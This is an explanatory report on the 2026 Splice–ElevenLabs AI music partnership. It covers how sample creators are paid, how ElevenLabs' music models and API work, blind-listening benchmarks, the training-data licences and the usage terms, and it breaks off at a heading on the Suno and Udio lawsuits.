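# The Splice and ElevenLabs partnership on AI music creation tools

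## What did Splice and ElevenLabs announce in May 2026?

Splice is a New York company that sells subscriptions to recorded sounds for people who make music on computers. ElevenLabs is an AI company best known for synthetic voices, and it has also offered software that generates music since 2025. On 19 May 2026, they announced a partnership. Splice plans to use ElevenLabs' music models to build a new range of AI tools for musicians and release them "later this year". The companies said they shared a commitment to AI music tools "grounded in respect and fair compensation for artists", according to *Splice partners with ElevenLabs to power AI music creation tools* (2026), a Music Business Worldwide article based on the press release.

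Splice's current system for paying the musicians who supply it depends on knowing whose recording a customer has taken. A tool that generates sound may not provide that information.

### Samples, loops and credits

A sample is a short recording, such as a drum hit or a guitar phrase, that a producer builds into new music. A loop is a sample cut to a whole number of bars so that it can repeat without a gap. Splice's website lists, for example, a reggaeton drum loop at 98 beats per minute, a tempo at which a four-beat bar lasts about 2.45 seconds and a two-bar loop just under five. Melodic loops also have a key. An acoustic guitar loop on the same page is in E minor at 71 beats per minute, and a producer working in another key or tempo has to change the loop's pitch or tempo to match.

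Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso", a hit from April 2024, is the best-known recent song made this way. Its beat uses three loops from *Power Tools Sample Pack III*, a collection on Splice by the producer Oliver. Any other subscriber could have downloaded them. Splice sells its sounds royalty-free, which means the customer licenses a sound once, may use it in any song, and owes nothing more however well the song does. So streams of "Espresso" do not in themselves earn the maker of the loops any further payment.

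The customer also doesn't get exclusive use of the sound. In 2020 the musician Asher Monroe accused Justin Bieber of taking the melody of "Running Over" from "Synergy", a song Monroe had released the year before. But both songs drew on the same sample pack, by the British producer Laxcity.

Sample creators, the musicians and producers whose recordings Splice sells, earn from downloads. Subscribers spend credits to download samples, and Splice also describes its payments to creators in credits. Splice promises on its website that if a subscriber uses an AI-made variation of a sound, the original creator "gets paid another credit".

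The producer then assembles the samples in a digital audio workstation (DAW), a program for recording, arranging and mixing music, such as Ableton Live or FL Studio. A plugin is a smaller program that runs inside the DAW and adds an instrument, an effect or a library. Splice has its own plugins, and MusicRow's *Splice Extends Creator Compensation Model With New Generative AI Tools* (2026) describes the AI tools that Splice launched in April 2026 as working directly in the DAW. Oliver, whose loops were used in "Espresso", supplied a testimonial for that launch.

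Unlike a library, a music model generates new audio. It is a neural network trained on many recordings, and it works from a written description, settings or other audio. Splice knows whom to pay when a subscriber downloads one of Oliver's loops, but a drum pattern generated from a typed sentence has no single recording behind it and no obvious person to credit. ElevenLabs' models can rework a known sample or make a sound from text alone. The May announcement covered tools in general rather than either use specifically.

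### The two companies

Matt Aimonetti and Steve Martocci launched Splice in 2013 as a service that let musicians work on projects together online. Splice added its sample subscription two years later and kept it when it closed the collaboration service in 2023. Kakul Srivastava, who came from Adobe, has run Splice since 2022.

Splice's library now holds more than three million licensed sounds made by people, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice launches AI tools that compensate sample creators* (April 2026) and Synthtopia's *Splice Create Combines A Full DAW With Integrated Sound Library* (November 2026). The best audience figures date from April 2025, when Splice bought the British instrument maker Spitfire Audio. Spitfire Audio's *Supercharging creativity* reported that Splice had over 10 million producers and creators, who downloaded a million sounds a day. That averages about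 one download per person every ten days, so the 10 million presumably include many people who rarely download anything.

Splice is a private company whose last reported valuation dates from February 2021, when Goldman Sachs led a $55 million investment that valued it at nearly $500 million. Music Business Worldwide was still using that number in May 2026 and gave no revenue for Splice. The valuation is a poor guide to what the company would sell for today, because it is five years old and generative music has arrived since.

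ElevenLabs is younger and much larger than Splice. Mati Staniszewski, its chief executive, and Piotr Dąbkowski, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2022. It began with text-to-speech software, which reads text aloud in a realistic voice, and then moved into dubbing, sound effects, conversational agents and music. Its first investors valued it at $9 million. In February 2026 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion, and by the time of the Splice deal it had said its annual revenue was above $500 million.

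Those spring figures are already out of date. In September, ElevenLabs (2026) reported that investors had bought $300 million of shares from its employees at a price that valued the company at $22 billion. Two months later, Bloomberg reported early talks about a new funding round at a $33 billion valuation. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report, in which one unnamed person also put annual recurring revenue at $700 million, up from the $600 million that ElevenLabs had reported in September. (Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions and contracts would bring in over a year if nothing changed.) ElevenLabs declined to comment. The $22 billion valuation is more reliable because investors bought shares at that price, while the $33 billion round is not due to start until early 2027.

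Even so, ElevenLabs is clearly the larger company, with yearly revenue that now exceeds Splice's last known valuation. ElevenLabs says little about music when it explains its growth, much of which it attributes to voice agents that talk to companies' customers and staff. Business and government clients bring in 55% of its revenue. Goldman Sachs has now invested in both companies, after joining ElevenLabs' September share sale as a first-time investor.

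### What the chief executives said

"In this second wave of AI in music, the creator comes first," Srivastava said. She added that Splice was building responsible products from the ground up, and that the partnership gave it access to powerful models for shaping those products.

Staniszewski said that ElevenLabs' models produce "studio-grade audio ready for commercial use", and that building them into Splice's workflow would bring them directly to working artists. "Ready for commercial use" is an assurance to users about both sound quality and rights, since producers must be free to release and sell what they make with the tool. His quoted remarks do not mention paying anyone whose recordings helped to make the tool.

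Music Business Worldwide misattributes one of the quotations. The body of its article correctly credits Srivastava with the sentence about responsible products, but a display quotation repeats it under Staniszewski's name. Interspace Music's *Splice and ElevenLabs Partner to Develop New AI-Powered Tools*, which drew on a report in the magazine MusicTech, also attributes the sentence to Srivastava, and only someone at Splice would say "our partnership with ElevenLabs". The error makes it appear that Staniszewski, ElevenLabs' chief executive, personally vouched for responsible products. He did not do so in the published quotations, and ElevenLabs' part in the promise rests on the joint phrase about respect and fair compensation.

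More than a year earlier, around the time Splice bought Spitfire, Srivastava had already described the AI components that Splice was building as "ethical, artist-first, where artists are fairly compensated for their work", in an interview quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Splice acquires Spitfire Audio for a reported $50m*. Splice's website contrasts its approach with music AI that "starts with a model", and says that its own starts with a creator who gets paid. Splice argues that its licensed catalogue, built up over a decade, lets it make AI tools that others cannot. The tools announced in May 2026 will start, at least in part, with a model that another company trained. That need not break Splice's promise to pay artists fairly, because a tool could feed a Splice sample into an ElevenLabs model and pay the sample's creator each time. But the licensed catalogue is no longer enough to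 show that creators were fairly paid for everything that goes into the result.

### What the companies left open

The published accounts do not say what Splice will build. Interspace Music reports that the companies had not shared the exact nature of the tools, and Music Business Worldwide names no product. Srivastava's remark that the models would "help shape what those experiences can be" suggests that Splice may not have decided. The decision matters a great deal to sample creators because a tool that alters an existing loop keeps a link to the person who recorded it, while one that generates a finished loop from a text prompt may not.

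The reports also refer only to ElevenLabs' "foundational music models", without giving a name or version. ElevenLabs had more than one music model, or soon would. Its 2025 Business Wire press release for the first one already mentioned plans for a later model with "Pro" in its name. Different models can be trained on different recordings, so a musician who wants to know whose work was used to train a Splice tool would need to know which model it runs on.

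Neither account mentions exclusivity. The deal can hardly bar both companies from other AI music partnerships, because ElevenLabs already had one with the DAW FL Studio to explore how its audio models could help producers, and Splice had agreed in December 2025 to develop AI tools with Universal Music Group. The deal could still include a narrower restriction, such as one that kept ElevenLabs from supplying rival sample libraries.

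The announcement also doesn't give a price, which affects how creators would be paid. Splice could include the new tools in its existing subscription, charge credits for each use, or sell them separately. Splice calculates creators' pay in credits, so a tool that charges credits would fit easily into the present system, but one with unlimited use for a flat fee would need another rule for dividing the money.

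Splice's catalogue of three million recordings, each tagged with its instrument, style and tempo, would make attractive training material for a music model. Srivastava spoke of Splice gaining access to ElevenLabs' models, but it is unclear from either account whether ElevenLabs gains access to Splice's sounds in return. Sample creators reading the news in May therefore could not tell whether their recordings would be used to train ElevenLabs' models.

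The largest gap is in the promise of fair compensation, which came without a rate, a method or a definition of who counts as an artist. At least two groups have a claim: the sample creators in Splice's library, and the performers and songwriters whose music ElevenLabs used to train its models, most of whom may have no connection with Splice. The word "creator" is no clearer, because Splice uses it for both its customers and its suppliers. On its website, Splice talks of giving creators the best ingredients and also of creators getting paid for them. Srivastava could have meant customers or suppliers when she said that the creator comes first.

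The two companies also had different payment schemes before the deal. Splice pays by the credit for a particular sound. ElevenLabs says it has paid out more than $11 million through its voice library, and Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform* (2026) reports that the company is extending a similar arrangement to music. As reported, the companies did not announce whether the joint tools would use Splice's scheme, ElevenLabs' or a new one.

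RightsTech reported a firmer commitment. Its *Splice Inks ‘Responsible AI’ Deal with ElevenLabs*, a one-paragraph summary of another article, says Srivastava is ensuring that any resulting product will compensate the original sample creators "with every use". Outsiders could test such a commitment, but RightsTech paraphrases her without quoting her, and none of her remarks in the two longer accounts goes so far. The wording is close to what Splice had said a month earlier about its own April tools, Variations, Craft and Magic Fit, so the summary may have applied an existing promise to products that did not yet exist. Music Business Worldwide reported that Splice had also said in April that every sound would stay traceable to its original creator, but neither of the longer accounts of the ElevenLabs deal contains that assurance.

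## How do ElevenLabs' music models make audio?

ElevenLabs documents what its music models accept and return, but not how they work. Other developers have published designs that show how a typed sentence can become a drum pattern. *A Quantized Native Runtime for On-Device Semantic Audio Generation* (2026) divides text-to-music systems into two broad families. One predicts a long series of discrete tokens that stand for sound, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The other, latent diffusion, starts with random noise in a compressed form and turns it into music over several steps. Stability AI's Stable Audio 3 uses latent diffusion, and *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes its design in detail.

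### How a typed sentence becomes sound

A stereo recording at CD quality contains 88,200 numbers per second, 44,100 for each channel. Generating all of them directly would take a great deal of computing, so Stable Audio 3 works on a compressed version with 32 times fewer numbers. One network, the encoder, replaces each 4,096 numbers per channel (about 93 milliseconds of sound) with 256 numbers in total. A second network, the decoder, turns the compressed version back into sound.

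The Stability AI team trained this pair of networks partly on how closely the rebuilt sound matched the original. They also trained the pair to keep musical information, such as which of the twelve notes of the scale are sounding, easy to find in the code. Then they froze both networks and trained a third, the generator, to produce new code.

To train the generator, researchers take the code of a real recording, mix it with random noise and have the network estimate what they added. *Adapting a Latent Audio Diffusion Model to Historical Guqin Recordings* (2026), which adapts Stable Audio 3 to a Chinese zither, sets out the arithmetic. Let z be a number in the clean code, n a random number, and t the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The network receives

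x = (1 − t) × z + t × n

and has to predict n − z, the direction that leads from music to noise. Suppose z is 0.8, n is −0.4 and t is 0.25. Then x is 0.5, and the right answer is −1.2. That answer is enough to recover the clean value, because 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8. Training repeats the exercise at every level of noise and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

The network also receives the recording's length and a written description of it, which a separate language model has converted into numbers. The description helps because it rules out most of the sounds that could be under the noise. The network makes smaller errors when it uses the words "reggaeton drums" than it would without them, so training strengthens the link between words and sounds.

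To make something new, the system starts with pure noise and a user's description. The network predicts the direction towards noise, the system moves part of the way in the opposite direction, and the process repeats. The first prediction is vague because many recordings would fit the description, but each step narrows the possibilities. The medium-sized version of Stable Audio 3 takes eight steps. The decoder then converts the finished code into sound. Evans and colleagues report that the medium model takes 1.31 seconds on an H200, a data-centre chip, and can generate up to 6 minutes 20 seconds of audio.

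The system never looks up a stored recording. What the generator learned from its training music is spread across 1.4 billion adjustable numbers, so a sound made from text alone has no obvious source to credit.

The same network can also repair or extend existing audio. To train it for this, researchers hide part of the code and leave the rest clean. By default, Stable Audio 3's training software hides the whole recording in 80% of examples, random stretches in 10%, and everything after the opening in the remaining 10%. The guqin researchers raised that last share to 60% because they mainly wanted the model to continue recordings. A generator trained this way can replace two bars in the middle of a loop with new ones that fit the bars on either side.

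ElevenLabs' documentation does not say which family its models belong to. The main reference page, ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music*, lists what the models can do but does not describe the network, its size or the form of its code. ElevenLabs' *Compose music*, the specification for the first model, mentions a random seed that starts the generation, but both diffusion and token models use randomness. The models can also edit the middle of a song, which diffusion models do naturally but other kinds can be trained to do. Stable Audio 3 shows how such a system can work, but ElevenLabs' own design remains unknown.

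### From the first Eleven Music to v2.5

ElevenLabs released the first Eleven Music model in August 2025. According to its *Changelog* (2025), the company opened the model's application programming interface (API) to all paying customers on 20 August. The API lets a developer's program send a description to ElevenLabs' servers and get an audio file back.

A later update let developers replace a section of a song and let users split a finished track into parts. ElevenLabs announced these features in a blog post, *Eleven Music: new tools for exploring, editing and producing music with AI*, and said more than 8 million songs had been made so far.

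Music v2 followed on 26 May 2026, a week after the Splice announcement, according to the trade site AI Musicpreneur. The site also reported that Splice would put ElevenLabs' models inside Variations, Craft and Magic Fit, the tools Splice had launched in April, but neither of the longer accounts of the deal names those tools.

In *Introducing Music v2*, ElevenLabs claimed that the model had better vocals and arrangements, improved editing, and the ability to make songs that move from opera to heavy metal and back. The company also cut its API prices for both versions by up to 50%. Developers had to wait until 15 June for general API access to v2, though they could ask the sales team about earlier access. The public API therefore offered only the first model when Splice and ElevenLabs announced their deal, but Splice may have planned to use v2.

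ElevenLabs released Music v2.5 on 11 September. Mulliner (2026) credits it with "richer melodies, more natural-sounding instruments, and greater depth" in *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*, but again reports no test. The model supports the same features as v2, so a company that had built a tool on v2 could switch by changing the model name in its requests, although it would still need to check that the results suited its customers.

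ElevenLabs plans to remove the first model on 31 January 2027. ElevenLabs' *Create composition plan* still lists it as the default for API requests, so requests that don't specify a model use it.

### ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative and the API

ElevenLabs sells access to these models in three ways. *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026) says the two finished products serve different customers with the same underlying technology.

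| Product | Intended for | Payment | Default model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic | People who write, remix and share songs | Free, or $9.99 a month for Pro | v2.5 |
| ElevenCreative | Creators and businesses that need music for videos, ads or games | Free tier, then credits from an ElevenLabs plan | v2 |
| API | Developers who build music generation into their own products | Paid ElevenLabs plan | First model |

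ElevenMusic is an app for making songs. Its Composer tool regenerates one section at a time and lets the user compare the results, and its Muse chatbot helps with writing. The app has also included a free library of AI sounds and loops since August. ElevenCreative offers music alongside other tools for making videos and voiceovers, and a user can place a generated track on a timeline beside speech and sound effects.

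The API is the most likely route for Splice because it wants to put the models inside its own tools. Splice could probably use at least the features in the public documentation, and large partners can also negotiate private ones.

### What another company can ask for

A developer can send the API either a plain description or a section plan. With a description, the developer may also set the length, from 3 seconds to 10 minutes. (The *Eleven Music* reference page gives a maximum of 5 minutes, but the API specification and the ElevenCreative guide, ElevenLabs' *Music*, both allow 10.)

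Section plans give more control. According to ElevenLabs' *Composition plans*, a plan for v2 or v2.5 can contain up to 30 sections, each 3 seconds to 2 minutes long, within the same 10-minute total. Each section has its own lyrics and up to 50 styles to include, such as "brushed snare", plus up to 50 to avoid. The first section's styles set the genre and tone for the rest.

Version 2 always enforces the length of each section, as ElevenLabs confirmed in a later changelog. In 2025, developers using the first model could let the lengths vary, which the company said generally improved both quality and speed. ElevenLabs has not published a comparison showing whether enforcing exact lengths still reduces quality or speed in v2.

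To edit a song, the developer first stores it on ElevenLabs' servers by generating it there or uploading a file. The next plan can combine parts of the stored song with new sections. ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting* gives the example of a one-minute film trailer in which the first 50 seconds stay unchanged and the model writes a new 10-second ending. The developer can also set how closely each new section should follow the sections next to it.

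A request can also use up to 30 seconds of a stored recording as a guide, with four settings for how closely the model should follow its musical character. This would be an obvious way for Splice to rework a known sample, because the request must include the stored recording's identifier. The apps have a simpler version called Audio Reference. ElevenLabs says this feature picks up the sound, tempo and mood of a clip without copying it, but warns that it may work poorly when the user wants a different genre, such as rap from a jazz recording.

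A company can also adapt the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. ElevenLabs now lets developers do this through the API with up to 50 audio files, and says the adapted model is ready in 5 to 10 minutes. Three million samples would provide plenty of material for this, but accounts of the Splice deal do not mention fine-tuning.

Producers often want stems, the separate parts of a mix, such as the drums or the bass. The API can split a finished file into six stems by default, according to ElevenLabs' *Stem Separation*, and the apps also offer two or four. Splitting a mixed recording can leave traces of one instrument in another's stem, which producers can avoid by generating the instrument on its own. In 2025, ElevenLabs' *Prompting Eleven Music* recommended putting "solo" before the instrument's name because the first model could not generate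 stems directly from a full track, and the company's current guide repeats the advice.

Tempo and key have no separate fields. A developer writes "120 BPM" (beats per minute) or "C major" among the styles, next to phrases like "upbeat pop", and relies on the model to follow them. ElevenLabs' *Best practices* says the model "accurately follows BPM and often captures the intended musical key". It also claims that the model follows both precisely enough for a producer to layer the result with other recordings. Those two statements don't fit together well, since "often" implies that the model sometimes misses the key, and a part in the wrong key will clash with the other recordings.

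### Why a sample library needs tighter control

Small errors do little harm in a complete song. If someone asks for a song at 123 beats per minute and gets one at 122, nothing else is playing that would reveal the difference. But a loop has to fit existing music, and its end has to connect smoothly to its start each time it repeats.

An eight-bar loop in 4/4 time (four beats to the bar) at 123 beats per minute lasts 8 × 4 × 60 / 123 = 15.6 seconds. A 1% tempo error puts its end about 0.16 seconds out, nearly a third of a beat. If nobody corrects it, the loop will be almost a full beat out after three passes. A DAW can fix a steady error of this size by stretching the audio slightly, but a tempo that drifts within the loop takes more work to correct.

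The API accepts lengths in whole milliseconds, so a developer could request 15,610 milliseconds, which is within a quarter of a millisecond of the right length. This sets the length of the file, but the model still determines the tempo. A file of the right length could still contain drums that run 1% slow, with the last third of a beat missing.

A loop can go wrong even earlier, in the plan. In an outside test in June 2026, described in *I Tried Out the New Ability to Generate Audio Data*, the developer Nishimura (2026) asked v2 to plan a 10-second city pop loop at 95 beats per minute, with a soft intro and a clean ending. The API returned a plan with both, but its length added up to 10.5 seconds. At that tempo, 10.5 seconds holds about 16.6 beats, so the file would restart partway through a beat. Four full bars would have taken 10.1 seconds. A developer who wants a loop therefore has to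 calculate the length from the tempo and write it into the plan, and should leave out the intro and ending that suit a song.

Once the plan was fixed, the files came out close to the planned length. Nishimura's 10.5-second plan produced a file of 10.512 seconds, and plans of 32 and 45 seconds produced files of 32.040 and 45.024. The MP3 format stores audio in blocks, which last 24 milliseconds at the setting Nishimura used. All three files are a whole number of blocks long, so the small excess probably comes from the format. Still, an extra 24 milliseconds of silence would leave an audible gap in a drum loop, so a sample library would be better off with uncompressed audio. Nishimura made only three files and did not measure their tempo.

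A loop's end must also join smoothly to its beginning. A cymbal still ringing when the loop ends, for example, should keep ringing when it restarts. ElevenLabs' method for making a seamless loop places the same 5-second slice at both ends of a plan and has the model generate a 3-second "glue" section between them. The glue leads back into the start of the slice, so a producer can extract the first slice and the glue and repeat those 8 seconds.

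That recipe needs adjusting for the loop at 123 beats per minute. The shortest section the API allows is three seconds, or a little over six beats, which is not a whole number of bars. A developer could instead keep six bars of the original (11.7 seconds) and have the model write the last two (3.9 seconds). The producer would still have to check that the new bars kept to the beat.

The 3-second minimum also prevents the models from directly generating much of what a sample library sells. A drum hit usually lasts less than a second, and a bar at 123 beats per minute lasts just under two seconds, so a user would have to cut either one from a longer result. In November 2026, ElevenLabs added an on-off setting for smooth loops to SFX v3, its separate model for sound effects. The documentation for the music models doesn't describe such a setting.

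A library also sells single parts. Someone who downloads a drum loop doesn't want a bass line in it, and *Best practices* advises users to say so in the prompt, for example with "no melody — just drums". Splice could make up for some of these weaknesses with software that measures the tempo and key of each result, stretches those that are slightly out and discards those that are too far out. Splice would still pay to generate the discarded sounds, so the models' accuracy would affect its costs as well as the quality of its sounds.

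### Independent tests

The best outside evidence on ElevenLabs' music comes from blind listening tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, plays people two tracks made from the same prompt and asks which they prefer, without naming the models. It uses standard settings throughout to keep the comparison fair, according to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win.

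Music v2 ranks tenth on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, with a rating of 1050, plus or minus 14. The first Eleven Music scored 1002, plus or minus 22. On the usual Elo scale, that 48-point gap means listeners would prefer v2 about 57% of the time, which supports ElevenLabs' claim that v2 was an improvement, though the improvement was modest. Mureka V9 leads with 1177, and listeners would prefer it to v2 in roughly two comparisons out of three. Suno V5.5 is second with 1171.

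*AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a newer Artificial Analysis ranking for songs with vocals, relies on a private panel of evaluators instead of public votes. Suno v6 leads with a score of 1144. No ElevenLabs model is in the top five, where the lowest score is 1051.

These rankings are of limited use to Splice because they measure which complete track people enjoy more. A model could win most of its comparisons and still miss the requested tempo by 1%, since listeners don't play the tracks alongside other music. *TTM-Bench* (2026) is closer to what a sample library needs because it compares the musical content of generated tracks with 100 reference recordings. The researchers tested 13 systems with it, but they say its combined score still needs checking against human judgement. The commercial systems were all from Google's Lyria and Stability AI's Stable Audio families, so the benchmark doesn't test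 ElevenLabs' claims about tempo and key.

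## Whose music were ElevenLabs' models trained on, and on what terms?

ElevenLabs says it licensed the music it used to train its models. It has named several companies that supplied recordings or songs, and journalists have obtained some of the terms. But its announcements don't list the artists, and they give the least detail about v2 and v2.5, the models Splice is most likely to use.

### Two copyrights in one recording

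A recorded song normally has two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the melody and lyrics, and usually belongs to the songwriters or their publisher. The other covers a particular recording, often called the master, and usually belongs to a record label or the performer. A band that records a cover version makes a new master of an existing composition.

Training involves copying audio files, each of which contains both a song and a recorded performance of it. Labels license the recordings and publishers license the songs on songwriters' behalf, so a licence from only one of them doesn't cover the whole file. In August 2025 ElevenLabs announced agreements with Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels and distributors, and Kobalt, a large independent music publisher.

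### The Merlin and Kobalt licences

ElevenLabs announced these agreements on the day it launched the first Eleven Music model, but they applied to a later model. ElevenLabs said in its press release that it had developed the first model with "a range of partners", and that Merlin's and Kobalt's artists and songwriters could take part in a successor called Eleven Music Pro. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*, ElevenLabs trained the first model on production music, which is written for videos, adverts and broadcasts. Billboard reported that ElevenLabs already had deals with Landr, a music production and distribution platform, and SourceAudio, which licenses millions of songs for video. Staniszewski named SourceAudio as one of the partners behind the current product, so its catalogue probably supplied some of the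 training music.

More is known about Kobalt's terms because journalists obtained its message to clients. Songwriters had to opt in, and a song qualified only if Kobalt controlled all of its mechanical rights (the rights to reproduce the composition) and Merlin had cleared the matching master recording. That would exclude songs with a co-writer at another publisher and recordings owned by a major label. Kobalt represents more than a million songs, and Merlin's members account for 15% of the recorded music market, but the overlap between the two must be much smaller than either catalogue. Kobalt's chief executive, Laurent Hubert, told clients that recordings from other licensed labels could qualify later. When the deals became public, it was unclear which songs ElevenLabs would get.

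Under the Kobalt deal, songwriters and publishers receive about half of the royalties, compared with typically about 25% from streaming. The owners of the recordings receive the other half. Kobalt also secured a "most favoured nation" clause, so if a label negotiates better terms with ElevenLabs, Kobalt's terms improve to match.

Each participant's share of the royalty pool depends on how many of their works ElevenLabs used for training, adjusted for how popular those works are on other digital platforms. Suppose the songwriters' half of the pool is $50,000 and the training set contains 10,000 equally popular songs. A writer with 20 of them would receive 0.2%, or $100. If the popularity adjustment tripled that writer's share, the payment would be $300. Neither Billboard nor Music Business Worldwide reported the size of the pool or how much of ElevenLabs' revenue goes into it, so the real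 figures could be far higher or lower.

Unlike a credit from Splice, a Kobalt writer's share depends on the music used to train the model, regardless of what customers ask it to make. It is also unclear whether the pool would include money from a partner such as Splice.

The Kobalt agreement applies worldwide and lasts two years, so it would end around August 2027 if it began when ElevenLabs announced it. Neither outlet reported what would then happen to a model already trained on Kobalt's songs. Deleting the audio files would not remove what the model had learned from them.

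Kobalt promised its writers that the model would not reproduce their lyrics, song titles or names, or make identifiable soundalikes. It also promised that an outside company acceptable to both sides would detect and block copyrighted material in the output, and that watermarks and fingerprints would help monitor how people used the music. However, ElevenLabs does not guarantee users in its *Music Terms* (2026) that any given output carries a watermark. This doesn't necessarily breach its agreement with Kobalt, but rightsholders can't assume they will be able to identify every track.

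Less is publicly known about Merlin's deal. Billboard's source described similar safeguards and a similar payment structure, and all of Merlin's licences are opt-in.

Kobalt's message also said that customers would use the model to make background music for brands and studios, novelty songs, and music for social media posts, and that the model would not replace traditional uses of the writers' work. A Splice tool would serve people who make records, and some of those records would compete with the songwriters' own. The listed uses may only have been examples, but writers who opted in because of them had little reason to expect a tool like Splice's.

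### What went into v2 and v2.5

ElevenLabs had planned to release Eleven Music Pro within months. Its next major model, v2, came out nine months later under a different name. ElevenLabs didn't mention Merlin or Kobalt in the launch posts for v2 and v2.5, so it is unclear whether either model was trained on music covered by those two deals.

The licensor ElevenLabs named in its v2 post was Believe, which distributes independent artists' music and owns the distributor TuneCore. Believe confirmed the agreement on 30 April 2026, less than four weeks before v2 came out. The same day, it said that it and TuneCore would block AI-generated tracks from unlicensed platforms. Music Business Worldwide reported no payment terms and did not explain how Believe's artists would give consent.

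The strongest claim about v2 is in The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera to metal transitions without losing musical coherence*, which reports ElevenLabs as saying that it trained the model only on licensed data, some of it from Believe. The current version of ElevenLabs' launch post is less definite, describing v2 as "built in partnership with artists, labels, and publishers" and cleared for commercial use. That wording doesn't rule out training partly on other music. ElevenLabs' music strategy lead, Derek Cournoyer, called its music model "fully licensed" in April, but that was before v2's release.

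ElevenLabs' launch post for v2.5 covers sound quality, downloads and users' rights, but not training data. The company may well have used only licensed music for this model too, but the post doesn't repeat that claim.

Even a fully licensed model may be trained on music by people who were never asked. Kobalt's songwriters had to agree to take part, but a label or production library that owns the rights to a recording can often license it without consulting the musicians who played on it. Splice has promised fair compensation, but a licence fee paid to a company doesn't necessarily reach the performers.

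### The Universal agreement

On 10 September 2026 ElevenLabs announced its first deal with a major label, a multi-year licensing and product development partnership with Universal Music Group, the world's largest record company. ElevenLabs will launch a platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of existing tracks, along with what the companies call "personalized vocal experiences". The platform will include only music from participating artists and songwriters. The companies also plan to develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters, and to add more products for fans later.

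Staniszewski said the partnership would ensure fair compensation for artists and songwriters. But The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* pointed out that the companies named no participating artists, gave no launch date and disclosed no financial terms. The article also asked who would own a vocal that a fan generated from a participating artist, and whether the fan could upload it to a streaming service.

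The fan platform will be separate from ElevenMusic and from the API. ElevenLabs released v2.5 the day after the announcement and noted that the Universal agreement "is separate from Music v2.5". So the deal isn't evidence that the model available to Splice was trained on Universal's catalogue. The Next Web reports that ElevenLabs built both the API and the app without a major-label licence. Universal also has its own agreement with Splice, but ElevenLabs doesn't connect the two in its announcement.

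The fan platform may not need a model trained on Universal's recordings either. A remix tool can take a licensed track as input and change it, much as ElevenLabs' existing reference feature starts from a clip. The companies have not said whether the licence allows training.

Universal's terms could also affect Kobalt, whose contract entitles it to match any better deal a label gets. In 2025 Music Business Worldwide suggested that this clause might put off large labels that wanted a bigger share than publishers. Universal signed anyway, but without the financial terms it is impossible to tell whether the label got a bigger share, or whether Kobalt's clause covers a separate platform.

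### What users may do with the music

ElevenLabs' music terms, last updated on 9 October 2026, apply to the API and the main ElevenLabs site. The ElevenMusic app has its own terms. Between the user and ElevenLabs, the user keeps all rights in the output, so ElevenLabs can't claim the track. But the terms can't create a copyright where the law doesn't recognise one in AI-generated music.

The plans differ mainly in how much music people can make and where they can release it.

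| Plan | Who can use it | Generation per month | Downloads per month | Release on streaming services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Individuals | 11 minutes | None | No |
| Starter | Individuals | 17 minutes | 30 minutes | No |
| Creator | Individuals | 62 minutes | 250 minutes | Yes |
| Pro | Individuals | 304 minutes | 500 minutes | Yes |
| Scale | Individuals and organisations with fewer than 10 employees | 1,100 minutes | 1,500 minutes | Yes |
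| Business | Individuals and organisations with fewer than 50 employees | 4,800 minutes | 4,000 minutes | Yes |
| Enterprise (two levels) | Anyone | Negotiated | Negotiated | Yes |

Every plan allows commercial use online and offline, but only the higher Enterprise level includes film, television, radio and larger commercial games. Free users must credit ElevenLabs and can't download their tracks, so their commercial rights have little practical use. ElevenLabs' earlier *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025) were much stricter, allowing no advertising or client work on individual plans and no offline commercial use on any plan below Enterprise.

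Prompts may not include the name of an artist, songwriter, label or publisher, the title of a song or album, or a distinctive part of a song's lyrics. Users must also have the rights to any audio they upload.

ElevenLabs' terms make users responsible for checking that the output is clear to use before they release it, so users have to notice if a generated melody closely matches an existing song. This weakens the assurance in Staniszewski's phrase "ready for commercial use". Splice could negotiate a promise that ElevenLabs would cover the cost of claims over such matches, but the published accounts of the partnership don't mention one.

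In the ElevenMusic app, ElevenLabs also blocks downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs, so users can remix another artist's song in the app but can't download the result to use in a DAW. Mulliner says that users on every plan have rights to what they make, although commercial use varies by plan, and that free users get five lossless downloads a day while Pro users get 400 a month.

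Splice could not work that way, because its customers need files they can use in their own music. ElevenLabs' API terms don't include a similar block. They rely on the customer's promise that it has the rights to whatever it submits, so Splice would have to make sure its agreements with sample creators allow this use.

### The rules for a company that builds on the models

ElevenLabs' standard terms prohibit something close to Splice's main business. They define a music library as any collection of output that other people can download, license or use in their own content, whether or not they pay. Customers may not build or contribute to one without written permission, which only Enterprise customers can negotiate. Splice would need this permission to add generated loops to its catalogue. Customers also may not let anyone else build a library, so Splice would need to settle what its subscribers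 may do. Otherwise, a producer who sold a sample pack made with a Splice tool could break the terms.

A separate rule restricts companies from giving others access to the models. In the 2025 terms, a company was a reseller only if it added little of its own to the models. ElevenLabs has since dropped that condition, and the current definition includes any company that makes a music model available through its own platform. A company that only generates music and distributes it through its own product is exempt. If Splice's staff made loops with the API and published them, Splice would need permission to create a library but probably would not be reselling the model. If Splice gave subscribers a text box that sent their prompts to the model, that would be closer to resale, although the wording is ambiguous.

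Authorised resellers must display ElevenLabs' name prominently beside their own, for example as "powered by ElevenLabs". Sample creators would then at least know which company's models a Splice tool used. However, Splice presumably has a private contract with ElevenLabs that could change any of these rules.

### The lawsuits against Suno and Udio

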